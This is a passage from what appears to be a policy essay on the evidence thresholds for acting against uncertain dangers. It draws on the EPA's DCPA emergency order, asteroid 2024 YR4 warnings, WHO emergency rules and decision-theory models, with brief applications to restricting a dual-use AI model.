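| Emergency suspension | Immediate, with any hearing held afterwards | Serious harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing takes |

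The statute does not define "emergency". In 1979 a federal court supplied the wording in the last row, by analogy with an earlier ruling on ordinary suspensions. Courts have also told the EPA to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm is, what the public gains from the pesticide, and how good the agency's information is.

In August 2024 the EPA used its emergency power against DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers spread on crops such as broccoli and onions. The agency had not taken this kind of action in almost 40 years (EPA, 2024). The main evidence was a study of pregnant rats. Thyroid hormones fell in the fetuses at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, a tenth of a dose that had no thyroid effect on the mothers. The EPA estimated that some people who handled the product were taking in as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In humans, a fall in these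 hormones before birth can permanently lower a child's IQ, and probably nobody would trace the harm to a pesticide years later.

The manufacturer, AMVAC, had already voluntarily stopped selling DCPA. However, growers still had stocks, they used the chemical on some crops all year round, and the EPA could not enforce a voluntary promise. The agency also considered DCPA's benefits, in what a court has called a "rough and ready balancing". Growers of kale, bok choy and green onions had few substitutes and stood to lose a good deal, but the EPA expected almost no effect on consumers. A hearing that ended in December would have been too late to protect a fetus exposed that autumn.

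The EPA had moved slowly before the emergency order. It had demanded the thyroid study in 2013, and AMVAC did not deliver it in full until August 2022, four months after the agency moved to suspend the chemical for lack of data. The EPA finished assessing people's exposure in May 2023. It then spent much of the next year discussing safeguards with the company, and in April 2024 it warned the public, as the Virginia Department of Health's *EPA Stops Use of Dacthal* (2024) notes. Almost 15 months passed between the exposure assessment and the emergency order, long enough for three suspension hearings in a row.

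Under the legal test, only the time still to come matters. That is the right way to protect the next child. But delay can help create an emergency, as it did with the levees in New Orleans, so an official reviewing an emergency order should ask why the slower procedure did not begin sooner.

### An asteroid and the next good look

The EPA compares how soon a pesticide could cause harm with how long its own procedures take. Astronomers who track asteroids also have to consider how long they must wait to learn more.

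Two UN-endorsed groups share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) links space agencies. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) proposed three levels of response:

- IAWN issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.
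- Space agencies start planning possible missions if an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.
- Governments should start preparing on the ground if an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.

Space missions take longer to prepare than evacuations, so planning for them starts earlier and at a lower probability of impact. IAWN and SMPAG describe the 1% level for warnings as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late.

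A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later it became the first asteroid to meet the criteria for a warning. The notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of a collision at 1.3% and the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres. An impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The notice also said that telescopes on Earth would be unable to see the asteroid from early April 2025 until June 2028. By that April, the probability might climb to "a couple tens of percent" or, more likely, fall below 1%.

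SMPAG met two days after the notice and decided that it was too early to act. It gave itself until around the end of April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, to decide on further steps. The probability rose over the next weeks, reaching 3.1% on 18 February. It then fell to 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% the day after, according to Sky at Night Magazine. By 23 February it was 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

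The estimated chance of impact rose up to 18 February, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that such a rise is normal even when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose an asteroid could pass through any of 100 equally likely positions, one of which is occupied by Earth. The chance of impact is 1%. If new observations rule out 70 of the empty positions, the chance rises to 1 in 30, or about 3%. The next observations will probably rule out Earth's position too, since 29 out of 30 such asteroids miss, and the chance will then drop to zero. The rise is a real change in the odds, but it is not a reason to expect them to keep rising.

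SMPAG's decision to wait was sound because the possible impact was almost eight years away and most of the useful information would arrive within weeks. If the question had still been open in April 2025, waiting would have used up much of the remaining time, because astronomers could not have observed the asteroid from the ground again for three years. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, judge that 2028 would have been too late to prepare a mission to deflect the asteroid. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found a favourable launch date near the end of 2028, but engineers could hardly have designed and built a spacecraft in the six months after the asteroid reappeared. The deadline for a decision was therefore the last good observation in 2025.

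People can also shorten the time it takes to learn. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Deen and Lam searched old images and found what seemed to be the asteroid in pictures from 2016, where its path implied that it would miss the Moon's center by about 22,000 kilometres. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe it when no telescope on the ground could. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss of 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, which settled the question two years early. De Wit and colleagues expect the problem to become more common as new surveys find many more small asteroids that fade before astronomers can measure their orbits well.

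### What counts as a health emergency

Disease outbreaks have no such timetable, and the international rules for them are looser. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

A government that detects an unusual outbreak first works through Annex 2 of the regulations, which contains four questions:

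- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* also requires governments to report any case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the answers. WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare an emergency, with advice from a committee of experts.

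None of the four questions is about how long a response would take or how quickly an outbreak is growing. That leaves a lot to judgment, and critics have faulted WHO's decisions for opposite reasons. WHO made its first emergency declaration in April 2009, over a new strain of influenza. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics said WHO had acted too readily. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, when nearly a thousand people had died, and critics said it had acted too late.

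The complaint about 2014 is stronger than the one about 2009. In April 2009 nobody knew how severe the new influenza would be, and a vaccine takes months to produce, so waiting to find out would have used up time that governments needed. The influenza turned out to be mild, but that does not show that the declaration was wrong. In 2014 WHO had months of evidence that the outbreak was spreading across borders, and treatment centres take time to build and staff.

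Both disputes also arose partly because WHO had only one level of alarm for very different events. Since 19 September 2025 it has had a higher one, the "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new top level of alert. Under the text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), a communicable disease qualifies if it already counts as an international emergency and meets four conditions: it has spread widely across several states, it exceeds what their health systems can handle, it causes substantial social or economic disruption, and it requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. A "high risk" of any of the first three is enough to meet that condition, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full.

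The same amendments changed "may" to "should" in the provision on governments keeping WHO informed when they know too little to answer the Annex 2 questions. The United States formally rejected the amendments and is not bound by them, and a few other countries also rejected them, mostly citing national sovereignty (South Centre, 2025).

The extra level should make it easier to raise an early alarm without implying that a global catastrophe is coming. It will not end the arguments over timing, because the regulations put no number on "high risk", so experts who agree on the facts of an outbreak can still disagree about whether the risk is high. The 1% threshold avoided this problem because 1.3% was clearly above it.

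### Features worth copying

All three sets of rules let officials act on a likelihood before anyone has proof, but the decisions are temporary. An emergency suspension of a pesticide lapses after 90 days unless the EPA has begun cancellation. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them. IAWN sends a second notice when the chance of an impact falls back below 1%, as it did for 2024 YR4. A quick decision based on thin evidence is much easier to defend if it expires automatically or if someone has to justify renewing it.

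It also helps to set the test before a case arises. IAWN and SMPAG had published the 1% level eight years before an asteroid first reached it, so no one could accuse them of choosing the number to make 2024 YR4 look frightening or harmless. The United Nations' *Outer Space* records that, after the first warning, IAWN told UN delegates it would next notify them if the chance of impact rose above 10% or dropped below 1%. Governments therefore did not have to react to every daily change.

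The asteroid comparison only partly applies to a new dual-use technology. Attackers may hurry once they learn that defenders are making repairs, whereas an asteroid does not react to being watched. Astronomers knew which month they would lose sight of 2024 YR4, but nobody can say when the next dangerous AI model will appear. A fixed percentage threshold is of little use if experts cannot agree on the probability to compare with it.

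The pesticide test is easier to adapt, because the agency knows roughly how long its own procedures take. In April 2026 an official could have asked whether attackers were substantially likely to get a model like Mythos before the banks could finish their repairs through ordinary channels. The official would have needed to know how long the repairs would take and the rough probability of attackers getting such a model in that time, but would not have needed an agreed date for when the danger would arrive.

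## Setting the probability at which to act

An official who knows roughly how likely a danger is must still decide whether it is likely enough to act on. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) explains that a threshold of 50% makes sense only if acting on a false danger would do as much harm as ignoring a real one. The harms are seldom equal, which is why people buy fire insurance even though their houses will probably never burn.

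Doctors have the same problem when they must treat patients before they know what is wrong. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be for treatment to do more good than harm. Their 1980 article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first. The method needs only a probability and an estimate of what each outcome is worth, so it works equally well for a restriction on a new technology.

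### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. B is the net benefit of acting if it is real, and H is the net harm of acting if it is not. Compared with doing nothing, someone who acts has a chance p of gaining B and a chance 1 − p of losing H. Acting is better on average if

pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, and dividing by B + H gives

p > H / (H + B)

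The right-hand side is the action threshold.

Suppose a restriction would cost 2 billion dollars whether or not the danger was real, and would avert a loss of 30 billion if it was. Then H is 2 and B is 28, the averted loss minus the cost of the restriction. The threshold is 2/30, or 6.7%. At a probability of 6% the restriction would lose 0.2 billion dollars on average, and at 8% it would gain 0.4 billion.

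Cheap measures are worth taking even at low probabilities. A warning that cost $10 million and would avert a $1 billion loss would be worth issuing if the probability of that loss were above 1%. The asteroid planners' thresholds fit this pattern, at 1% for a warning and 10% for preparations on the ground. The threshold for the bank meeting of April 2026 was close to zero.

The official has to define p carefully. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that it is easy to count the same doubt twice. Their example is a drug that prevents about 81% of repeat blood clots but, they estimate, has a 4.8% chance of causing serious bleeding. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, a doctor should prescribe the drug when the patient's chance of another clot is above 5.9%, which is 4.8% divided by 0.81. Some doctors might treat the next clot as the "disease" and then also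 reduce the benefit of treatment because only 7.1% of untreated patients had another clot, which would give them a threshold of 83%.

The same mistake is possible with a dual-use technology. The 30 billion dollars might be an average, based on a one in three chance that someone will use the capability, if it is real, in an attack costing 90 billion. In that case p should be the probability that the capability is real. Lowering p because an attack might never happen would count that doubt twice and make the danger look a third of its true size.

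Doctors often wait for a much higher probability than the calculated threshold before treating. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found that the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis of the lungs was about 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors seem to count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death they failed to prevent. Officials may feel the same about a needless restriction, since critics can trace it to whoever ordered it. Anyone who thinks this attitude is justified can raise H openly, so that others can judge whether the weight is reasonable. In the example, moving the threshold from 6.7% to 30% would mean raising H from 2 to 12, which counts each dollar of needless cost six times.

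### Whether to study first

Now suppose the official can commission a study for 0.1 billion dollars. It raises an alarm for 90% of real dangers and clears 80% of false ones. The official will impose the restriction after an alarm and do nothing after a clean result. If the study takes no time, its average gain over doing nothing is

p × 0.9 × 28 − (1 − p) × 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 25.6p − 0.5

The three terms are the benefit from real dangers that the study catches, the cost of restrictions after false alarms, and the price of the study. The average gain from restricting at once is

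28p − 2(1 − p) = 30p − 2

Studying beats doing nothing if 25.6p > 0.5, which means p is above 2.0%. It beats restricting at once if 25.6p − 0.5 > 30p − 2. That simplifies to 4.4p < 1.5, which means p is below 34.1%.

| Probability that the danger is real | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2.0% | Do nothing |
| 2.0% to 34.1% | Study, and restrict only after an alarm |
| Above 34.1% | Restrict at once |

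Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the general formulas. If a study costs k, catches a share s of real dangers and clears a share c of false ones, the limits are

lower limit = [(1 − c)H + k] / [(1 − c)H + sB]

upper limit = (cH − k) / [cH + (1 − s)B]

Far outside these limits, the study would be a waste of money because its result could not change the decision. By Bayes' rule, an alarm would raise a probability of 1% only to about 4%, still below the action threshold of 6.7%. A clean result would lower a probability of 50% only to about 11%, still above the threshold. A more accurate study might still be worth buying. At the same price, one that never made a mistake would be worthwhile at starting probabilities from about 0.4% to 95%.

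Böttcher and Felder show that the study is worth most to an official whose probability estimate is exactly at the action threshold. That official gains about 1.2 billion dollars on average from the study, after subtracting its price, because without it they would have no reason to prefer acting over not acting.

This calculation assumes that a study gives a yes or no, but many studies give a score. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a score as a yes or no with a fixed cutoff makes the study zone too narrow, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the danger was beforehand. Suppose the study reports low, medium or high concern, and that so far both medium and high have counted as alarms. Real dangers produce a high result 60% of the time, and false ones 5% of the time. An official who starts from a low probability should restrict only after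 a high result. With that stricter cutoff, the study catches fewer real dangers but causes far fewer needless restrictions, and it becomes worth commissioning when the prior probability of danger is about 1.2% instead of 2.0%.

### The cost of delay

Real studies take time. Let d be the part of the benefit lost if the danger is real and the restriction starts after the study instead of now. A study like the one in the earlier example, which added 10 percentage points to the chance that protection would come too late, would make d about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the 30 billion at stake.

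An alarm now leads to a benefit of 28 − d instead of 28, so the average gain from studying first becomes

p × 0.9 × (28 − d) − (1 − p) × 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = (25.6 − 0.9d)p − 0.5

The gain from restricting at once is still 30p − 2. Solving as before gives a study zone from p = 0.5 / (25.6 − 0.9d) to p = 1.5 / (4.4 + 0.9d).

| Cost of delay d, in billions of dollars | Study first if p is between |
|---|---|
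| 0 | 2.0% and 34.1% |
| 5 | 2.4% and 16.9% |
| 10 | 3.0% and 11.2% |
| 15 | 4.1% and 8.4% |
| 20 | 6.6% and 6.7% |
| More than 20.1 | No probability |

The two limits meet at the action threshold of 1/15, or 6.7%. Setting the lower limit equal to 1/15 gives 25.6 − 0.9d = 7.5, so d is 20.1. If d is larger than that, the official should restrict at once if p is above 6.7% and otherwise do nothing.

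On this basis, we can define an emergency as a case where delay has a cost, acting now is better than doing nothing, and no available study is worth the delay it would cause. Suppose an official puts p at 10%. Restricting at once gains 1 billion dollars on average. Studying first gains 1.6 billion if d is 5, but only 0.7 billion if d is 15. The evidence is the same in both cases, but only the second is an emergency. A high probability alone does not make a case an emergency. If p is 50% and d is zero, the official should act, but a month's delay would lose nothing.

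Whether a case is an emergency also depends on which studies are available. A danger may be too urgent for a three-month study but leave time for a two-day test, because the shorter delay makes d smaller. Before anyone declares an emergency, it is worth asking for the fastest test that could change the decision.

*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. The paper notes that this cost can grow in several ways. It can rise by the minute, as with a bleeding patient, or stay near zero until a deadline and then jump. Often nobody knows exactly when the deadline will come. The attackers' progress in April 2026 was closest to an uncertain deadline.

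*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, a medical program that keeps refining its estimate of what is wrong with a patient until more calculation is no longer worth the delay. In a case of possible life-threatening breathing trouble, it stopped after 20 seconds. When the researchers lowered the penalty for delay in the same case, it continued for 40 seconds.

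Horvitz and Rutledge also show that the action threshold rises while people wait, because acting later prevents less of the loss. In the restriction example, the threshold becomes 2 / (30 − d), where d is the cost of the delay in billions of dollars. It is 8% after a delay costing 5 billion dollars and 20% after one costing 20 billion. Urgency is therefore a reason to act early on weak evidence, but justifying the same measure after a delay takes stronger evidence.

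Tuberculosis doctors seem to follow this pattern without calculating it. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors in South Africa chose whether to test, treat or do neither for a series of imaginary patients who also had HIV. From these choices, the researchers calculated that testing stable hospital patients was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients the range was 0.08% to 23%, so doctors would treat many more of them without waiting for a test. For unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, an infection around the brain, every threshold was 0%, meaning that doctors would treat them at once on any suspicion. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that a patient's threshold changes as their condition improves or worsens.

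The calculation so far assumes that the official must choose between restricting and studying. A temporary restriction that can be lifted after the study would change the calculation, as would an irreversible choice.

### Why facts alone do not set the threshold

Two officials can agree on every fact and still set different thresholds. Suppose both put the probability at 5%. One counts only the money, which puts the threshold at 6.7%, so this official does nothing. The other thinks the deaths in an attack would be as bad as losing another $20 billion. That raises B to 48 and lowers the threshold to 4%, so this official acts. More research into the technology would not settle their disagreement.

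In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make such judgments too, even when they only say whether a hypothesis is true. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug was free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects.

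Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, which Heather Douglas defines as "the chance that one will be wrong in accepting (or rejecting) a scientific hypothesis" (quoted in Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). Her main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. If scientists choose a standard of evidence that produces many false positives, dioxins look more harmful than they are, and governments overregulate them. A standard that produces many false negatives leads to too little regulation.

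The most common objection to Rudner's argument, according to Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is that it confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. A scientist could report a probability of 5% and leave the decision whether to act to the official. That is good advice for the final report, but the scientist still has to make judgments to arrive at the probability. Douglas described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will report a higher probability of harm than one who counts none. People who test AI models have to make similar choices about which partial successes to count.

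Statistical conventions can also contain hidden judgments. Medical researchers often recommend keeping the established treatment unless a trial finds a statistically significant advantage for the new one. Manski objects that this standard limits one kind of error more strictly than the other and ignores how much harm each does. He would multiply the probability of each error by the loss it causes. In the restriction example, missing a real danger causes 14 times the loss of acting on a false one. An official in that position should not dismiss a result for falling just short of significance, as the cell-growing result did in the trial with 153 novices.

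Analysts can therefore help most by reporting a range of probabilities and the borderline judgments that raised or lowered it. The official, who answers to the public, can then choose the values of H and B.

### When nobody can agree on a probability

Some proposals would protect AI systems that have a significant probability of being sentient. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that such a threshold is little help when nobody can tell which systems meet it. The same difficulty arises with any danger that has no track record.

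Sometimes experts can at least agree on a range. Dominitz and Manski (2026) describe a method for this case in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. It uses regret, the difference between what someone gets and the best they could have got. Under minimax regret, a person chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose p is somewhere between 1% and 20%. If the official does nothing and p is 20%, the regret is 30 × 0.2 − 2, or 4 billion dollars. If the official restricts and p is 1%, the regret is 2 − 30 × 0.01, or 1.7 billion. Restricting has the smaller maximum regret, so the official restricts. The method amounts to comparing the middle of the range with the action threshold. Here the middle is 10.5%, which is above the 6.7% threshold. If experts lowered the top of the range to 10%, the middle would fall to 5.5% and the decision would change.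 This is a serious weakness, because experts know least about the ends of a range, and an advocate can change the decision by stretching one of them.

If the official doesn't have even a range for the probability, they can only compare what happens if the danger is real with what happens if it isn't. They can use maximin, choosing the option with the least bad worst case, or use minimax regret again. The table shows the results of both rules for the original restriction and for one that costs 29 billion dollars.

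| Option (amounts in billions of dollars) | Loss if real | Loss if false | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict, at a cost of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing instead | 30 | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Restrict, at a cost of 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Do nothing instead | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

Maximin and minimax regret both lead to the cheap restriction, but they give different answers about the expensive one. An official using maximin would spend 29 billion dollars for certain, because losing 29 billion is slightly better than losing 30 billion. An official using minimax regret would do nothing, because the restriction could save at most 1 billion and could waste 29 billion. Maximin is hard to defend here because it leads to the same choice even if everyone strongly suspects that the danger is imaginary.

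The minimax-regret choice is sometimes a partial measure. Manski shows that a planner who can treat people differently can reduce the greatest regret by splitting them between two options. In the cheap case, the planner would restrict about 93% of users, which makes the greatest regret 1.9 billion dollars, compared with 2 billion if everyone were restricted. Splitting works for a medicine, where the harm grows with the number of patients, but is much less suitable for a tool that a single thief could use to cause the whole loss.

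*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) recommends maximin for AI. Tokson rightly argues that regulators need not wait for exact numbers when most experts in a field see a substantial risk of catastrophe. But he also says that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms. Policymakers who compare those estimates are no longer using maximin but making a rough version of the threshold calculation.

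The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to save maximin by limiting when it applies. By Steel's account, Gardiner would use it only if nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel replies that such decisions are easy, so most other methods give the same answer, as both did for the cheap restriction. Gardiner's limited version offers no guidance when the precaution is expensive or might fail.

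### Precaution that rules out every option

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to guide decisions without agreed probabilities. In *Paralyzing Principle* (Regulation magazine, 2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a range of versions, from weak ones that no reasonable person could reject to strong ones that would mean rethinking regulation altogether. In *Precautions & nature* he argues that the strongest versions are incoherent. If officials must avoid every step that creates a risk of harm, they can neither allow a risky technology nor restrict it, because restrictions also create risks. For example, blocking a tool that finds software flaws could leave hospitals open to attack.

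Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. In its mildest form, officials count unlikely disasters, which people tend to neglect, at their full expected loss. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. An official willing to pay up to twice the expected loss would restrict at 3.3% in the example instead of 6.7%. Officials would focus on the worst case only when probabilities are unavailable, and even then Sunstein wants them to consider the precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates.

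Steel defends precaution more broadly. Other defenders have suggested applying it only to harms supported by some minimum of evidence, but Steel points out that this does not help if the harm from the precaution also meets that minimum. In his version, each rule combines a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a recommended measure, and the measure must be proportionate. Manson, reviewing *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, explains that proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of two precautions.

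For example, a government might adopt the rule "restrict any technology that could plausibly cause a loss of 1 billion dollars". If the restriction itself costs 2 billion, the rule would forbid the restriction too. If the government raises the figure to 10 billion, the rule no longer forbids the restriction but still supports it for a technology that could plausibly cause a loss that large. To be efficient, the government would then have to look for a measure that prevents the same loss for less than 2 billion.

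This answers the charge that precaution must contradict itself, but officials can get almost any result by choosing the harm condition. Steel says that climate change could reasonably count as a catastrophe, since it could severely harm many millions of people, while a carbon tax costing 1–3.5% of world output by 2050 would not. Manson asks how anyone can compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Under the threshold method, people must make that comparison openly because they have to put both harms on one scale.

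Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats precaution separately as a decision rule, a standard of evidence and a type of procedure, but Steel wants it to be all three at once. Scientists would then lean towards finding harm, and regulators would apply a cautious rule to their findings. In the restriction example, suppose an analyst believes that p is 4% but reports 8% to be on the safe side. The official imposes the restriction because 8% is above the threshold of 6.7%, which already allows for the greater cost of missing a real danger. If the analyst's actual estimate of 4% is right, the restriction loses 0.8 billion dollars on average. Caution should enter the calculation only once, through H and B, where other people can see it.

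### Small chances of enormous harm

There is still a good argument for adding an allowance for harms that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski cite the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin's idea that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. In the restriction example, a $5 billion allowance would lower the threshold from 6.7% to 5.7%. Dominitz and Manski limit how much difference a surprise could make. Without limits, the allowance could outweigh everything else in the analysis.

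The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 how this can happen, using climate change as his example. Because scientists have limited data on extreme warming, its probability may fall only slowly as they consider worse outcomes. The table shows the difference this makes by comparing a slow decline, in which a loss ten times larger is five times less likely, with a fast one, in which it is a hundred times less likely.

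| Loss in dollars | Chance, slow case | Adds to expected loss | Chance, fast case | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 0.1 billion | 1 in 100 | 0.1 billion |
| 100 billion | 1 in 500 | 0.2 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 billion | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 billion |
| 10 trillion | 1 in 12,500 | 0.8 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 billion |
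| 100 trillion | 1 in 62,500 | 1.6 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001 billion |
| Total | | 3.1 billion | | 0.11 billion |

In the fast case the official can ignore the lower rows. In the slow case the last row contributes more than half of the total, and further rows would increase it without limit. A restriction costing 2 billion dollars that prevented all these losses would be worthwhile if the official counted the last row, but not if they stopped at 10 trillion. The official cannot learn from ordinary experience whether the chance in the last row is 1 in 62,500 or 1 in 10 billion.

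Weitzman's own result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerned welfare instead of money. He assumed that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, with no upper limit as they approach having nothing. Combined with probabilities that fall slowly as outcomes get worse, this assumption made the expected loss infinite. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on how the analyst treats the extremes, not that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change.

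William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, accepted the mathematics but argued that the theorem applies only under special conditions. Society would have to be willing to pay almost any amount to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, and people do not behave that way about other dangers, such as asteroids. When Nordhaus ran his model with extreme settings, catastrophe followed only if the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments did not respond.

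Nordhaus argues persuasively that the loss must have some limit, and with a limit the expected loss is finite. But Weitzman's practical point still holds, because someone has to choose the limit, and the table shows that this choice can determine whether to act. Governments also need time to respond, and they may not have it if a new weapon spreads in weeks, whereas climate change develops over decades.

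Without a limit, the threshold calculation can justify almost anything. Someone who claims that a technology might cause $2 quadrillion of harm lowers the threshold for a $2 billion restriction to one in a million, and they can lower it further by claiming a larger harm. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

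One way to block such claims is to ignore every probability below a fixed minimum, but people can get around the minimum by dividing a danger into parts. If an analyst lists 20 kinds of attack separately, a total chance of 1 in 100,000 becomes 20 chances of 1 in 2 million, each small enough to ignore. It is better to consider the remote dangers of acting as well as those of not acting. A ban on a branch of biology, for example, has some tiny chance of preventing the discovery that would have stopped a future plague. Unless evidence makes one of these remote outcomes more likely than the other, neither is a reason to act.

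The evidence needed is usually an explanation of how the harm would happen that specialists can check. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had one, and they could test it by calculation. When the claimed harm is vast but very unlikely, such a check is normally a better first response than an expensive restriction. But if a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that it contains a mistake is almost certainly higher, so it is worth paying a second team to repeat the work independently.

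## Deciding whether to wait and learn more

An official who studies a danger before acting can still act later, but some actions cannot be undone. For example, once a company publishes the files that make up an AI model, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. If it holds the files back, it can still publish them next year. Option value is the benefit of keeping that choice open until the company knows more.

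The idea comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered wild land that someone wants to build on. If the land is preserved, developers can still build on it later, but building can't be undone. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more about the land's value will therefore understate the case for preserving it, even if the planner isn't risk-averse. The economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year.

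### What a year of learning is worth

Suppose an official must decide whether to allow an irreversible release. The release is worth +10 if the technology is harmless, which is 90% likely, and −60 if it is harmful. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 2.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −60 | +3 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +8 | 0 | +7.2 |
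| Wait, learn nothing, then release | +8 | −60 | +1.2 |

Releasing now has a positive value, but waiting is worth more than twice as much if the official learns the truth during the year, because they can then block a harmful release. If they learn nothing, they face the same odds with a smaller benefit, and would have done better to release at once.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986) show in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* that option value is the difference between what new information is worth to someone who has waited and what it is worth to someone who has acted. Here, learning the truth raises the value of waiting from 1.2 to 7.2, so it is worth 6 to an official who has waited. It is worth nothing after an irreversible release, so the option value is 6. Delay loses 1.8 on average (2 times 90%), which leaves waiting better by 4.2.

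Whether the official should wait depends on what they are likely to learn. If the year has a chance q of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 1.2 + 6q, which is more than 3 only if q is above 30%. An imperfect study that caught 90% of real dangers and cleared 80% of false ones, like the one in the restriction example, would still make waiting worth about 5.2. The need for more research is a reason to wait only if someone can say what the research is likely to show.

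The official must also be able to act on the answer. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a chance to decide later is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to make the later choice and limited losses in the meantime. Learning that a technology is harmful doesn't help an official who has no power to block it. A company that holds back a model gains little if a rival will publish a similar one in six months.

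### When learning calls for more caution, and when it does not

Many decisions are matters of degree, such as how many people may use a tool. In these decisions, expecting to learn more can favour either a smaller or a larger first step. The economist Larry Epstein found a general condition for telling which in 1980, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it. People should take a smaller step now if better information later would lower, on average, the future value of having made that step slightly larger, and a larger step if it would raise that value.

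One of Epstein's examples is a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price is a reason to buy fewer machines. If they can't, it is a reason to buy more, because a firm without machines could not take advantage of a high price.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applied the idea to products whose harm builds up with use, as with asbestos or greenhouse gases. In its model, people consume such a product in two periods and learn more about the harm from research in between. The prospect of this research has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period. People expect to adjust their later consumption to the results, which makes them better off overall and lets them consume more at first. But this also makes their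 future less predictable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less in the first period.

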